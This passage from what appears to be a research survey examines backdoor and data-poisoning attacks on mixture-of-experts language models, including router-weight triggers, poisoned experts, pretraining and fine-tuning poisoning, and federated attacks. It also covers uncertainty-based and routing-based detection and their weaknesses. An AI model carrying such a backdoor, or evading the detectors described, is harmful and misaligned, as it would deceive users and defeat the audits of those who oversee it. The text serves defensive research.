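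The clearest example of a backdoor stored in router weights is Load Hijack, the attack that Zhang and colleagues used to slow models down. None of the other attacks in this section shows that an attacker can do this. BadMoE freezes the router, BadSwitch restricts its choices from outside, and BadPatches changes only the training data.

A router scores each token separately, but Load Hijack redirects the tokens that come after the trigger. The router can only distinguish these tokens by the traces of the trigger that attention has mixed into their vectors. The attack doesn't change the attention weights, so an ordinary model's vectors must already contain traces that a retrained router can use. The attacker therefore doesn't have to train the rest of the model to detect the trigger.

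The training makes the routing depend on the trigger by penalising the router when the trigger makes too little difference:

$$\text{penalty} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - (m_{\text{triggered}} - m_{\text{ordinary}})\big)$$

Here *m* is the share of router probability that goes to the target experts, and γ is the difference in *m* that the attacker wants between the two kinds of prompt. If γ is 0.5 and the shares are 0.9 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.2. Raising both shares equally doesn't reduce the penalty. A later stage penalises any departure from the original router's behaviour on ordinary text, which makes the change harder to notice.

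Load Hijack is good evidence that router weights can hold a hidden trigger, but it doesn't show that they can produce an answer of the attacker's choice, because Zhang and colleagues trained the model to keep predicting text normally when the trigger was present. The attacker also has to know which GPU holds which experts, and Zhang and colleagues exclude systems that move experts around while running.

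Load Hijack appears to be the only published attack on a language model that puts a backdoor in the router weights alone. No published experiment seems to have made a model give a chosen answer by changing only those weights. Zhang and colleagues describe BadMoE as poisoning the router as well, but this contradicts the description by Wang and colleagues, who developed it. Prompt-only attacks on routing, such as *Misrouter* (2026), are a different problem because they steer an unmodified model, so there is no tampering to find.

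An attacker who changes only the router would have to change the model's answers using its existing experts. In Mixtral, the router can choose any of 28 pairs of experts in each of 32 layers, so one token has about 10<sup>46</sup> possible routes. Some of these might make the model label a negative review "positive", but the attacker would need a route that does so reliably for many reviews. Changing a few experts as well, as BadMoE does, is probably easier.

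An auditor should still check the routers. Mixtral's routers contain about a million of its 46.7 billion weights, so comparing them with the original checkpoint takes little work. A difference would not prove tampering, because legitimate fine-tuning can change routers too.

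## Experiments with one poisoned expert or poisoned training data

Someone who uploads a whole checkpoint controls every weight, but many MoE models have more than one author. One person may train an expert, another may combine it with experts from elsewhere, and much of the training text comes from strangers on the web. Attackers in these positions control less of the model, but some can still do a lot of damage. Few experiments have tested this on MoE models.

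### Building an MoE from other people's models

A developer can assemble an MoE from existing dense models. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Meta's Llama-2 7B and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. In each layer, the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original model became the four experts. The researchers averaged the attention weights, on the assumption that attention is less specialised, and added a new router. They then trained the combined model on another 80 billion tokens, partly so that the router could learn where to send each token.

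One team trained all four of those experts, but a builder can also use models from strangers. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) reports that people have made thousands of merged models with MergeKit, a free toolkit for combining models. According to its documentation, the toolkit's MoE script, *mergekit-moe*, takes the attention layers from one base model and the feed-forward networks from several Mistral or Llama models of the same size.

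The builder may not have to train anything. *Create Mixtures of Experts with MergeKit* recommends a method in which the builder lists a few example prompts for each expert, and the script sets up the router by averaging the model's internal vectors for those prompts. *MOE with Mergekit/Mixtral*, a public recipe, combines models from at least three uploaders this way. It assigns one model prompts such as "story telling" and another prompts such as "programming".

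This builder can read every weight but usually can't see how the suppliers trained their models. Good scores on programming tests are weak evidence of how an expert behaves on anything else, so the builder also gets whatever else the supplier put in.

Some designs give suppliers even more control. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) describe a system for organisations that can't share their data. Each organisation trains an expert alongside a frozen public model, then hands over the expert and its router vector. The merged models have up to 37 billion parameters and scored an average of 41% better than the public model across 31 tasks.

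A FlexOlmo supplier therefore helps decide when its expert runs. If a dishonest supplier doubled its router vector's length, the vector's dot product with every token would also double, raising the expert's score wherever that product was positive. No one seems to have published an experiment that attacks FlexOlmo this way. The design also makes defense easier, because the builder can remove one supplier's expert and router vector without retraining the rest.

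### MoEvil: one harmful expert among four

In Kim and colleagues' MoEvil attack, the attacker supplies one expert and never sees the router. The honest experts dilute the poisoned expert's effect, and the router may not choose it because the builder trains the router only on ordinary tasks. The attacker prepares the expert before release to overcome both obstacles.

Kim and colleagues made four experts from Llama-3.2-3B, one each for mathematics, programming, common-sense reasoning and biomedical questions, and poisoned only the mathematics expert. The combined model has 9.6 billion parameters and uses two experts per token. Acting as the model's builder, they then trained the router on 5,000 examples and kept the experts frozen. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B.

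The harmfulness score is the percentage of 520 harmful requests to which the model gives a reply that an automatic classifier rates as harmful. For comparison, Kim and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to poison the expert:

| Preparation of the mathematics expert | Llama expert alone | Llama MoE | Qwen MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 2.50 |
| Training to prefer harmful replies to safe ones | 96.73 | 0.77 | 6.15 |
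| Fine-tuning on harmful replies | 96.15 | 51.92 | 35.19 |
| MoEvil | 96.54 | 79.42 | 64.04 |

MoEvil raised the number of harmful replies from 3 to 413 in the Llama model and from 13 to 333 in the Qwen model. The poisoned Llama expert still solved 80.1% of the mathematics problems, compared with 80.8% for the clean one, so a builder would not notice the poisoning from its task scores.

Harmful requests themselves set off MoEvil's behaviour, with no secret trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense of the earlier sections and is much easier to find. If a builder sent the Llama model ten randomly chosen harmful requests, the chance of ten safe replies would be less than one in a million. Testing the downloaded expert alone would expose the attack even faster. The attack succeeds only against builders who skip such tests or who accept an unsafe expert because they expect the other experts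 to make up for it.

The simpler attacks show why that expectation is risky. The expert poisoned to give harmful replies was extremely harmful alone but almost harmless in the four-expert Llama model. When Kim and colleagues removed the programming expert, the model's harmfulness score rose from 0.77 to 58.46, apparently because the router had been sending most of the relevant tokens to that safe expert. A builder could test the full model, find it safe, and later make it dangerous by removing an unpoisoned expert.

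Fine-tuning on harmful replies had the opposite pattern, scoring 51.92 with all four experts but only 3.65 without the programming expert. MoEvil was much steadier, scoring between 69.42 and 82.69 in the three combinations that left out one safe expert. MoEvil's special preparation makes the attack more reliable, but an attacker who accepts the risk of failure may not need it.

### When the router picks the poisoned expert

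Kim and colleagues also measured the poisoned expert's routing weight while the model wrote the opening tokens of harmful replies. In 11 of the Llama model's 28 layers, its average weight was above 0.33, well above the level in the clean model. They conclude that the router must pick the expert in these layers. A weight above 0.33 does guarantee this for a single token, because two other experts can't both have larger weights if the weights sum to one. But weights of 0.70 and 0 on two tokens average 0.35, so the router may still leave the expert out for some tokens.

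The difference in routing weight shrinks after about ten tokens, which is late enough for the attack because the first few words of a reply largely determine whether a model refuses or complies. A log of routing decisions would show the mathematics expert being used for requests that contain no mathematics. Averaging over a long reply could hide this, much as averaging over a long prompt hides BadMoE's trigger.

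The attack's success depends heavily on which expert the attacker supplies. Poisoning the programming expert instead gave a score of 90.38, while poisoning the reasoning and biomedical experts gave 15.38 and 4.62, respectively. Those two experts learned to answer with a single letter, which has little in common with a long harmful explanation, so the router probably selected them less often. Adding safe experts, for a total of six experts, also weakened the attack, lowering the score from 79.42 to 54.62.

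The type of router has no consistent effect, so a builder can't rely on a particular router for protection. When Kim and colleagues used a router that picks one expert per token, the score fell to 32.88 with Llama but rose to 85.77 with Qwen.

After assembly, these models were trained on only 5,000 examples, or at most about 5 million tokens, while Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained on 80 billion. Longer training that also updates the experts might weaken the attack, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't test whether a backdoor with a secret trigger would survive assembly, which would worry a careful builder more.

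### A few hundred poisoned documents

An attacker can plant only a tiny part of a large model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents.

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that placed random gibberish after a trigger, to teach the model to do the same. They trained 72 models in total, varying the amount of data and using three random seeds per setting.

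The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of text that the models wrote with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of at least 50 as a success, and every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended with an increase above 200.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's normal training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If attackers had to poison the same share as in the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400 documents. A larger training set also gives attackers more places to insert text, so poisoning may get easier as models grow.

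Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with other tasks. They continued pretraining Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

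None of the models they pretrained is an MoE. An MoE could require more poisoned documents, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts per token, so with even routing each expert in a layer would process about 52,500 of the 420,000 poisoned tokens. But if the router sent most of the trigger and gibberish tokens to the same few experts, those experts would process nearly all of the poison. The attention layers process every token in either case. The number of documents required may well be nearly constant for MoE models too, but nobody seems to have checked.

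Another open question is whether such a backdoor survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, although they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether poison survives this later training, but used poison that has no trigger. The attacker inserts text into public discussions so that the model prefers one answer over another.

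When such text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced the difference from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points, so about 40% of the effect remained. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained. This is mildly reassuring about biased opinions, but a backdoor might last longer because clean examples rarely contain its trigger and so do little to correct it.

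*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison, measured by how much the poison harms predictions on clean text, depends on model size and on how far training has progressed. This finding and that of Souly and colleagues can both be true, despite their apparent conflict, because a backdoor can work reliably without affecting clean text at all.

### Poisoned fine-tuning and the spread over experts

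The evidence on MoE models is better for fine-tuning, which costs much less than pretraining. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and some of that data may be harmful. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, tested this on eight MoE models. For three of them, they mixed 500 harmful examples with 5,000 ordinary ones, and for the five larger models they used 500 harmful examples alone. The scores are the percentage of replies to harmful requests that a classifier rated unsafe:

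| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Mixed | 0 | 62 to 64 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Mixed | 3 | 37 to 49 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Mixed | 0 | 70 to 72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Harmful only | 2 | 84 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Harmful only | 1 | 67 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | Harmful only | 2 | 83 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Harmful only | 7 | 79 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Harmful only | 7 | 78 |

The ranges cover two ordinary tasks, dialogue summarisation and writing database queries. About 9% of the examples in the mixed data were harmful, a far higher share than in the pretraining experiments. As with MoEvil, the behaviour needs no secret trigger, so a provider who tests the fine-tuned model on harmful requests can find it.

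The study also looked at what happens to routing. Earlier work had found that harmful requests consistently activate certain experts, and that switching those experts off makes a model less safe even if all the weights stay the same. Fine-tuning might therefore make a model harmful by sending requests to different experts. To measure this, the researchers compared the router's shares before fine-tuning, *s*, with those after it, *s′*, on the last token of each harmful request:

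$$\text{drift} = \sum_{i} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{s'_i}$$

The drift is zero if the shares don't change. In the four-expert example from the first section, it would be 0.41 if the first and second experts swapped scores, and 1.84 if the first and fourth did.

Drift and harmfulness rose together during training in the three models where drift was tracked. This strong correlation is not conclusive evidence that drift causes harm, because any two quantities that grow during training will be correlated. Better evidence is that SafeMoE, the study's defence, limits drift and also greatly reduces harmfulness. Ordinary fine-tuning with no harmful examples also caused some drift and some harm, so drift alone doesn't show that a model was attacked.

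If this explanation is right, poisoned data can affect the whole model without making any one expert harmful. An auditor who tested each expert separately might find nothing wrong, so they would also have to compare routes.

Much less is known about how a backdoor spreads across experts when the attacker supplies only data. Zhao and colleagues identified the experts with the most distinctive gradients at poisoning rates from 1% to 70%. But gradients measure how strongly training changes an expert, and they don't show whether the backdoor depends on it. A more direct test would be to poison the data, let training update every weight, and then restore the original experts one at a time, much as Wang and colleagues did with BadMoE's infected pair. The backdoor might be in many experts, or mostly in the attention layers.

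### Federated training

In federated learning, participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them. A dishonest participant can poison its data or alter the weight changes directly. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) compared the two attacks on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. An attacker who altered weight changes needed to control 8 participants for the backdoor to succeed half the time, while one who only poisoned data needed 400.

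The difference arises because the server averages the participants' changes, which shrinks each one. With 100 equal participants, one participant's change counts for 1% of the average, but the participant can restore its full size by multiplying it by 100. Poisoned data can't easily have this effect. The server can also see the enlarged change, which is why some servers limit the size of each contribution.

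Such limits don't always help. *FedLNS* (2026) raised the share of malicious participants from 0 to 40% while training a GPT model. Perplexity rose by 28% with plain averaging, by 48% when the server limited the size of changes, and by 15 to 36% with four other robust methods. The paper's own method held the increase to 3%. But its perplexity was already 1,247 without any attack, while Mixtral's was 9.10 on ordinary web text in the Load Hijack experiment. The two tests use different texts, but we can learn little about useful models from one this weak. The attack also damages the model generally instead of planting a backdoor.

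*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) uses stronger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 20 to 50% malicious participants. Both models are dense, and there appears to be no published study of poisoning in federated MoE training.

An MoE could be more vulnerable because different participants' data may use different experts. Suppose only 5 of 100 participants have data that reach a certain expert, and the server averages the changes to that expert over those five. One dishonest participant among them then has 20% of the influence on the expert, instead of the 1% it would have if all 100 contributed. Whether so few participants would use an expert in practice would depend on the data, but a server could at least record how many contribute to each one.

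### What each kind of access has achieved

The experiments measure different things, so their percentages don't form a ranking:

| What the attacker controls | Result | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A whole checkpoint (Wang and colleagues) | Chosen output on about 98 to 100% of triggered inputs for most tasks | Simple outputs and fairly small models |
| Router weights only (Zhang and colleagues) | 92 to 96% of assignments in triggered prompts go to one processor | No chosen answer |
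| Training and serving code (Zhao and colleagues) | ASR of 90 to 100% on classification | Almost no effect in the re-test with ordinary routing |
| One expert (Kim and colleagues, MoEvil) | Harmful replies to 64 to 79% of harmful requests | No secret trigger; little training after assembly |
| Fine-tuning data (Kim, Song and colleagues) | Unsafe replies to 37 to 84% of harmful requests | No secret trigger; high share of harmful data |
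| Image training data (te Lintelo and colleagues) | ASR of 84 to 97% with 0.05% poisoned images | Image classifiers only |
| Pretraining documents (Souly and colleagues) | Gibberish after a trigger with 250 documents | Dense models only |
| Some participants in federated training (*How To Backdoor Federated Learning*) | Backdoor works half the time with 8 of 80,000 participants | A word-prediction model from 2018 |

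Only attackers with access to a whole checkpoint have reliably made an MoE language model give a chosen answer to a secret trigger under ordinary routing. Experiments that give the attacker less access either make the model harmful without a trigger or use other kinds of models. This is probably due more to what researchers have tried than to limits on what attackers can do. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples with a trigger can plant a backdoor in a dense model, and nothing about expert routing obviously prevents the same in an MoE model.

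Two missing experiments would help most. One would add a trigger to a single supplied expert and check whether the backdoor survives assembly. The other would repeat the 250-document experiment while pretraining an MoE. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as OLMoE, so a group with similar resources could run it.

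## Measurements: uncertainty scores on backdoored models

If poisoned examples count as evidence, a model trained on them should be unusually certain about inputs that contain the trigger. Several research groups have tested this on image classifiers, and most of their results agree with the prediction. But some attacks make the model less certain about these inputs, and in one experiment on language models, the trigger changes the model's confidence but not its answer. Every backdoored model in these measurements is dense, so the results apply to MoE models only by analogy.

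### Triggered images under dropout

In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to find the poisoned images in a training set. They reasoned that a trigger is easier to learn than an image's natural features, so a model should be less uncertain about images that contain a trigger. To test this, they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained an 18-layer classifier on it. They ran the classifier with Monte Carlo dropout and measured how much the probability of its top class varied between runs.

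Uncertainty was much lower on poisoned images than on clean ones for the BadNets attack, which puts a small pattern in one corner of the image, and for most of the other attacks. WaNet and Adaptive-Blend were the exceptions. WaNet uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, and uncertainty on its poisoned images sometimes matched or exceeded that on clean images. Adaptive-Blend overlays a faint picture, and uncertainty on its poisoned images was slightly higher than on clean training images.

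Both of these attacks also add images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. These images probably weaken the model's association between the trigger and the attacker's label, much like the honest examples that contradicted the poisoned ones in the earlier Bayesian example. Li, Chen and colleagues first suspected that dropout hadn't disrupted the images' natural features enough. But when they tripled the pixel values to disrupt the images further, the difference between clean and poisoned training images under WaNet became even smaller.

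Results for an older uncertainty score, STRIP (2019), show the reversal more clearly. STRIP blends each image with several clean ones and measures the entropy of the model's predictions. A trigger often survives the blending, so STRIP flags images with low entropy. On CIFAR-10, it caught all the BadNets images and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the clean ones. Under WaNet, it caught only 5.0% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10.1% of the clean ones. Flagging images at random at that rate would have caught about twice as many, so the poisoned images were less likely than clean ones to have low entropy.

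In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, published four years before PSBD, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried using dropout to check incoming images. They counted how often dropout changed an image's predicted label. They expected a high dropout rate to change the labels of most clean images but not those of triggered ones. The check worked for a traffic-sign model and for two face-recognition models with different triggers. It failed for a model that reads handwritten MNIST digits, where triggered images changed labels about as readily as clean ones.

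Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the digit model, which has only four layers. Few of its neurons carry the backdoor, so dropout can easily disable it. A related method of theirs, which adds random noise to the weights instead of switching neurons off, separated triggered digits from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.93. The two results are compatible because noise disturbs the few backdoor neurons without removing them.

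They conclude that dropout can detect triggers in complicated models but not in very simple ones. This is only a reasonable guess, because there were just four backdoored models, which also differed in their images and triggers. It's also unclear whether an MoE model would behave like the complicated models or the simple ones. A large language model is far more complicated than a digit-recognition model, but BadMoE's backdoor depends on just two experts.

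### Measuring how far a prediction shifts

Since the spread between dropout runs was unreliable, Li, Chen and colleagues checked whether dropout changed the predicted label. For both BadNets and WaNet, a suitable dropout rate changed about 80% of predictions on clean CIFAR-10 images and almost none on poisoned images. Nearly all the clean images whose labels changed moved to the attacker's target label.

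Their explanation is that training biases some neurons towards particular classes, and poisoning strengthens the bias towards the target label. Heavy dropout erases many of the features that identify a clean image, so the biased neurons determine the prediction. The model already predicts the target label for a poisoned image, so that prediction stays the same. As evidence, the researchers show that the internal features of a clean image and its triggered copy became almost identical under dropout. The explanation is incomplete, because on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, most of the changed predictions went to classes other than the target, though poisoned images still kept their labels.

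The resulting score, prediction shift uncertainty (PSU), measures how much confidence the model loses in its original answer:

$$\text{PSU}(x) = P_c(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_c^{(i)}(x)$$

Here *c* is the class the intact model picks for image *x*, *P* with subscript *c* is the model's confidence in that class, and the sum runs over *k* predictions with dropout. Suppose the intact model's confidence that a clean image shows a cat is 0.95, and three runs with dropout give "cat" probabilities of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. Their average is 0.10, so the PSU is 0.85. If the intact model's confidence on a poisoned image is 0.99 and the three dropout runs give 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the PSU is only 0.02.

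This example suggests why PSU can work where the spread between runs fails. The clean image's three probabilities have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so a score based on their spread would rate the model as fairly certain. PSU compares them with the intact model's confidence, so it detects the large drop.

The defender needs a set of clean images equal in size to 5% of the training data, but doesn't need their labels. The defender uses these images to help choose the dropout rate and to set the threshold. The method flags every training image whose PSU is below the 25th percentile of the clean set.

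With 10% of the images poisoned, the method caught most of them in all three collections that Li, Chen and colleagues tried:

| Image collection | Average over seven attacks: caught / clean wrongly flagged | WaNet | Adaptive-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% / 13.6% | 100% / 11.6% | 98.2% / 18.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 95.5% / 19.2% | 99.6% / 11.5% | 89.9% / 19.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% / 12.1% | 95.9% / 8.6% | 94.9% / 9.5% |

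Adaptive-Blend is harder to detect partly because it poisons only 1 or 2% of the images. At 1%, about 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned. The method would catch 491 of them but also flag about 9,100 clean images, so only about 5% of the flagged images would be poisoned. Discarding a fifth of the training data may be acceptable when data are plentiful, but the same false-alarm rate would make the score useless for blocking prompts on a busy chatbot.

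Li, Chen and colleagues also tested the method against attackers who know about it and train the model to have low PSU on all its images. The method still caught at least 96.7% of the poisoned images because it adjusted the dropout rate to the altered model. They didn't test attackers who try to raise PSU on triggered images alone, which could also be possible. They acknowledge that the method has little theoretical support and that they tried it only on fairly small image models.

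### Inspecting the whole model

High confidence can also help a defender decide whether a model has a backdoor. *Confidence Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) introduces a detector called DTInspector, based on the observation that effective attacks usually make a model very confident about its poisoned training images. The gap in confidence between poisoned and clean images can be small. In one test on CIFAR-10, when the attack success rate (ASR) reached 85%, average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned images and 0.92 on clean images with the same label.

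The proof of a link between confidence and attack success assumes that the trigger's change to the image is small enough to ignore. This is a serious weakness, because a model uses the trigger to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the link than the proof.

DTInspector makes the small difference in confidence easier to detect. For each label, it takes the 50 training images the model is most confident about and the 50 it is least confident about. It then learns a patch that changes the model's answer on most of the high-confidence images, and applies the same patch to the low-confidence ones. If the label is clean, the patch usually changes those answers too. But many of the high-confidence images for the attacker's target label contain the trigger, so the easiest patch to learn is one that covers it up. That patch has little effect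 on the low-confidence images, because most of them lack the trigger.

For example, if the patch changes 46 of 50 low-confidence answers for every label but one, and only 5 for that one, that label is probably the attacker's target. DTInspector gave the right result for 16 of 17 combinations of attack and image collection. It flagged none of the four clean models, while a simpler comparison of high- and low-confidence images flagged two.

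An attacker can choose the poison to weaken confidence-based detection. When Wang, Yao and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, DTInspector still detected a backdoor with a 72% attack success rate but missed one with a 66% rate. The second attack is less effective, as they note, but a backdoor that works two times in three could still do a lot of harm.

A defender who deleted every image that PSBD flagged might still train a backdoored model. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, PSBD caught 98.3% of 5,000 poisoned images, which left 85 undetected. Wang, Yao and colleagues used a different trigger and reached an ASR of 78% with only 50 poisoned images.

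*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) offers a guarantee for some attacks. The detector adds random noise to images and measures how strongly the classifier's answers concentrate on one label. A backdoor tends to increase this concentration. The detector then compares the result with those of clean reference models using conformal prediction, which turns rankings into limits on error rates. With 99 reference models, for example, a new clean model has a 1% chance of scoring above all of them if it is statistically similar to them.

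This part of the guarantee limits false alarms. CBD guarantees detection only if the trigger makes a small enough change to the image and keeps working when noise is added. It may still catch other attacks. These conditions are hard to apply to language models, because inserting a word isn't a small numerical change in the way that slightly altering pixel values is. The guarantee also applies to the model as a whole, so it doesn't certify that a particular input is clean.

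### Which scores should raise an alarm?

Low uncertainty is the warning sign for many backdoors, whereas monitors for unfamiliar inputs usually look for high uncertainty. PSBD, which treats low scores as suspicious, had an average AUROC of 0.967 on Tiny ImageNet. Treating high scores as suspicious would turn the same measurements into an AUROC of 0.033, and the monitor would rank almost every triggered image as safer than the clean ones.

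Flagging low uncertainty instead of high uncertainty would miss adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool an unmodified model. Jin and colleagues found that adversarial examples changed labels more readily than clean images when the model was altered slightly, while triggered images kept their labels even after larger alterations. The researchers therefore propose two checks, with a small alteration to find adversarial examples and a large one to find triggered images.

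A monitor could flag both unusually high and unusually low scores. If flagging 5% of clean inputs is acceptable, it might flag the highest-scoring 2.5% and the lowest-scoring 2.5%, but it would miss some attacks that a one-sided alarm would catch. WaNet would still be a problem for ordinary dropout uncertainty, because its triggered images can have scores in the normal range.

Low uncertainty is also normal for easy inputs. A language model should be almost certain that Paris is the capital of France, and a monitor that flagged every such answer would be useless. PSBD avoids some of this problem by using enough dropout to change most clean predictions. An input is suspicious mainly because its prediction stays the same under dropout, and less because the model is confident without it. Researchers would have to measure whether a language model's answers to easy questions are as stable under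 dropout as its answers to triggered ones.

### A trigger that changes only the confidence

The image studies measure uncertainty under attacks meant to change the model's answer. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) attacked the uncertainty itself, training language models so that a trigger makes the probabilities of the possible answers nearly equal but leaves the top answer unchanged.

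Suppose a question has six options, and the model gives a probability of 0.90 to the right one and 0.02 to each of the others. The entropy is 0.49. If the trigger changes these probabilities to 0.20 for the right option and 0.16 for each of the others, the entropy rises to 1.79, almost the maximum for six options. The model still picks the right answer, so checking only its answers would not reveal the change.

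Zeng, Jin and colleagues tested four dense models: Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B. They measured uncertainty by entropy and by the size of a conformal prediction set, a list of answers that should include the right one with a chosen probability and is longer when the model is less certain. Under the entropy measure, the attack counted as successful on a question if the trigger raised the entropy. Under the set-size measure, it counted as successful if the attacked model's list was longer than the original model's. The reported attack success rate (ASR) is the lower of the two results.

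With a short phrase as the trigger, the ASR was 100% for three models and 97.2% for Yi-34B. The attack also worked on most models in settings that differed from the training data. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the ASR fell to 76.8% for Mistral but was 100% for the other three. On biomedical questions, it was 57.2% for Mistral and much higher for the others.

The success measure counts any rise in entropy, however small, so a harmless phrase that raised entropy on half the questions and lowered it on the other half would score 50%. Mistral's 57.2% is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison with harmless phrases. The results near 100% are much more convincing, since random variation would hardly ever raise entropy on nearly every question.

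Three attempts to remove the backdoor from Mistral had little success. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean examples left the ASR at 100%, and removing words that were improbable under a small language model reduced it only to 98%. Setting the smallest 20% of the weights to zero reduced it to 76.8%.

In these experiments the trigger raises uncertainty, so a monitor that looks for high scores would flag triggered inputs, and one that looks for low scores would miss them. But the attacker may want the inputs flagged. If a hospital system sends uncertain answers to a doctor, an attacker could use the trigger to overload the doctor with correct answers to review, or to make people distrust the system.

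Training can change a model's confidence separately from its answers, which is the larger problem for defenders. An attacker who can make the probabilities nearly equal could probably also make them resemble those of an ordinary clean answer. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this, and they used only multiple-choice questions. Still, their results are a good reason not to treat a model's stated confidence as independent evidence of whether someone has tampered with it.

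### Randomness in the router

Two projects have developed uncertainty scores specifically for MoE models. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (September 2025), Li adapted the router of IBM's Granite-3.1, an MoE language model with 3 billion parameters, and compared three places to add randomness:

- **The router's weights.** The model uses several plausible versions of the weights and averages their routing shares. The versions come from dropout, from a distribution fitted to the weights during training, or from an ensemble of ten routers.
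- **The router's scores.** A small extra network learns a bell-shaped distribution over the experts' scores for each token, and the model draws several sets of scores from it. One version treats the scores as independent, and another also learns how they vary together.
- **The choice of experts.** Another small network predicts how random the choice should be for each token, and the model then draws experts at random instead of always taking the top *k*.

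The first test measured how well the choice of experts withstands small random noise. Li compared the experts chosen before and after adding noise by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either set. If the router first picks experts 1 and 2 and then picks 1 and 3, the result is 1/3, or 0.33. The ordinary router averaged 0.650, while the version that learns how scores vary together reached 0.897.

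That version also reduced expected calibration error by more than 94% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, with about the same accuracy as the ordinary router. To test unfamiliar inputs, Li fine-tuned the model on those science questions and then mixed in medical ones. The entropy of the model's final prediction separated the two groups with these results:

| Router | AUROC |
|---|---|
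| Ordinary | 0.762 |
| Dropout on the weights | 0.793 |
| Random choice of experts | 0.812 |
| Random scores, independent | 0.844 |
| Random scores, varying together | 0.853 |

*Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, March 2026) develops the approach with random scores, which produced the gains in calibration and detection described earlier. Both projects show that adding a little randomness to the router can greatly improve warnings about benign but unfamiliar questions.

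Neither set of results shows how the scores behave when a trigger is present. Li's tests cover noise, calibration and changes of subject, and Li and Wicker warn that their method doesn't by itself prevent poisoning or backdoors. None of the studies in this section measures an uncertainty score on a backdoored MoE model. BadMoE did audit the routers of the models it attacked, but it measured how far routing had moved rather than uncertainty.

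Better stability could help an attacker, because a router that keeps its choices steady under random noise may also keep sending triggered tokens to an infected expert. Li's main experiments also make routers random only in the layers where noise changed the choice of experts most. An infected expert in another layer would still receive its tokens from an ordinary router.

Whether the random router's uncertainty reveals a backdoor may depend on who trains it. Li adds the randomness in a final round of fine-tuning, after the ordinary router is trained. If that round includes poisoned examples, the router can learn to assign low uncertainty to the trigger. But someone who downloads a tampered checkpoint could do this fine-tuning on clean data, so the new part of the router would never be trained on the trigger. The router might then be unusually uncertain about triggered tokens, although it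 might be just as uncertain about rare but harmless words. Testing this on BadMoE's attacked models would take fairly little compute, because only the routers need training.

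## Defence trials: filtering, auditing, rerouting and replacing experts

A defender who doesn't trust a model's confidence scores can still clean the prompts, retrain the model, keep tokens away from certain experts, or compare the weights with an older copy. Wang and colleagues tried all of these against BadMoE. Most trials used Mixtral with the backdoor that adds a fixed insult to the reply. Before any defence, this backdoor worked on every triggered prompt. Methods developed for dense models barely weakened it. Methods that target the experts weakened it much more, but they either damaged the model or required a clean copy of it.

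### Filtering prompts and scanning for planted phrases

ONION is a filter that deletes words that seem out of place. It leaves out each word of a prompt in turn and uses a small language model to measure the perplexity (PPL) of the rest:

$$\text{suspicion}_i = \text{PPL}(\text{whole prompt}) - \text{PPL}(\text{prompt without word } i)$$

If a prompt has a perplexity of 400, removing an ordinary word might lower it to 390, which gives that word a score of 10. Removing a stray rare word might lower it to 150, which gives that word a score of 250. The filter deletes every word that scores above a threshold.

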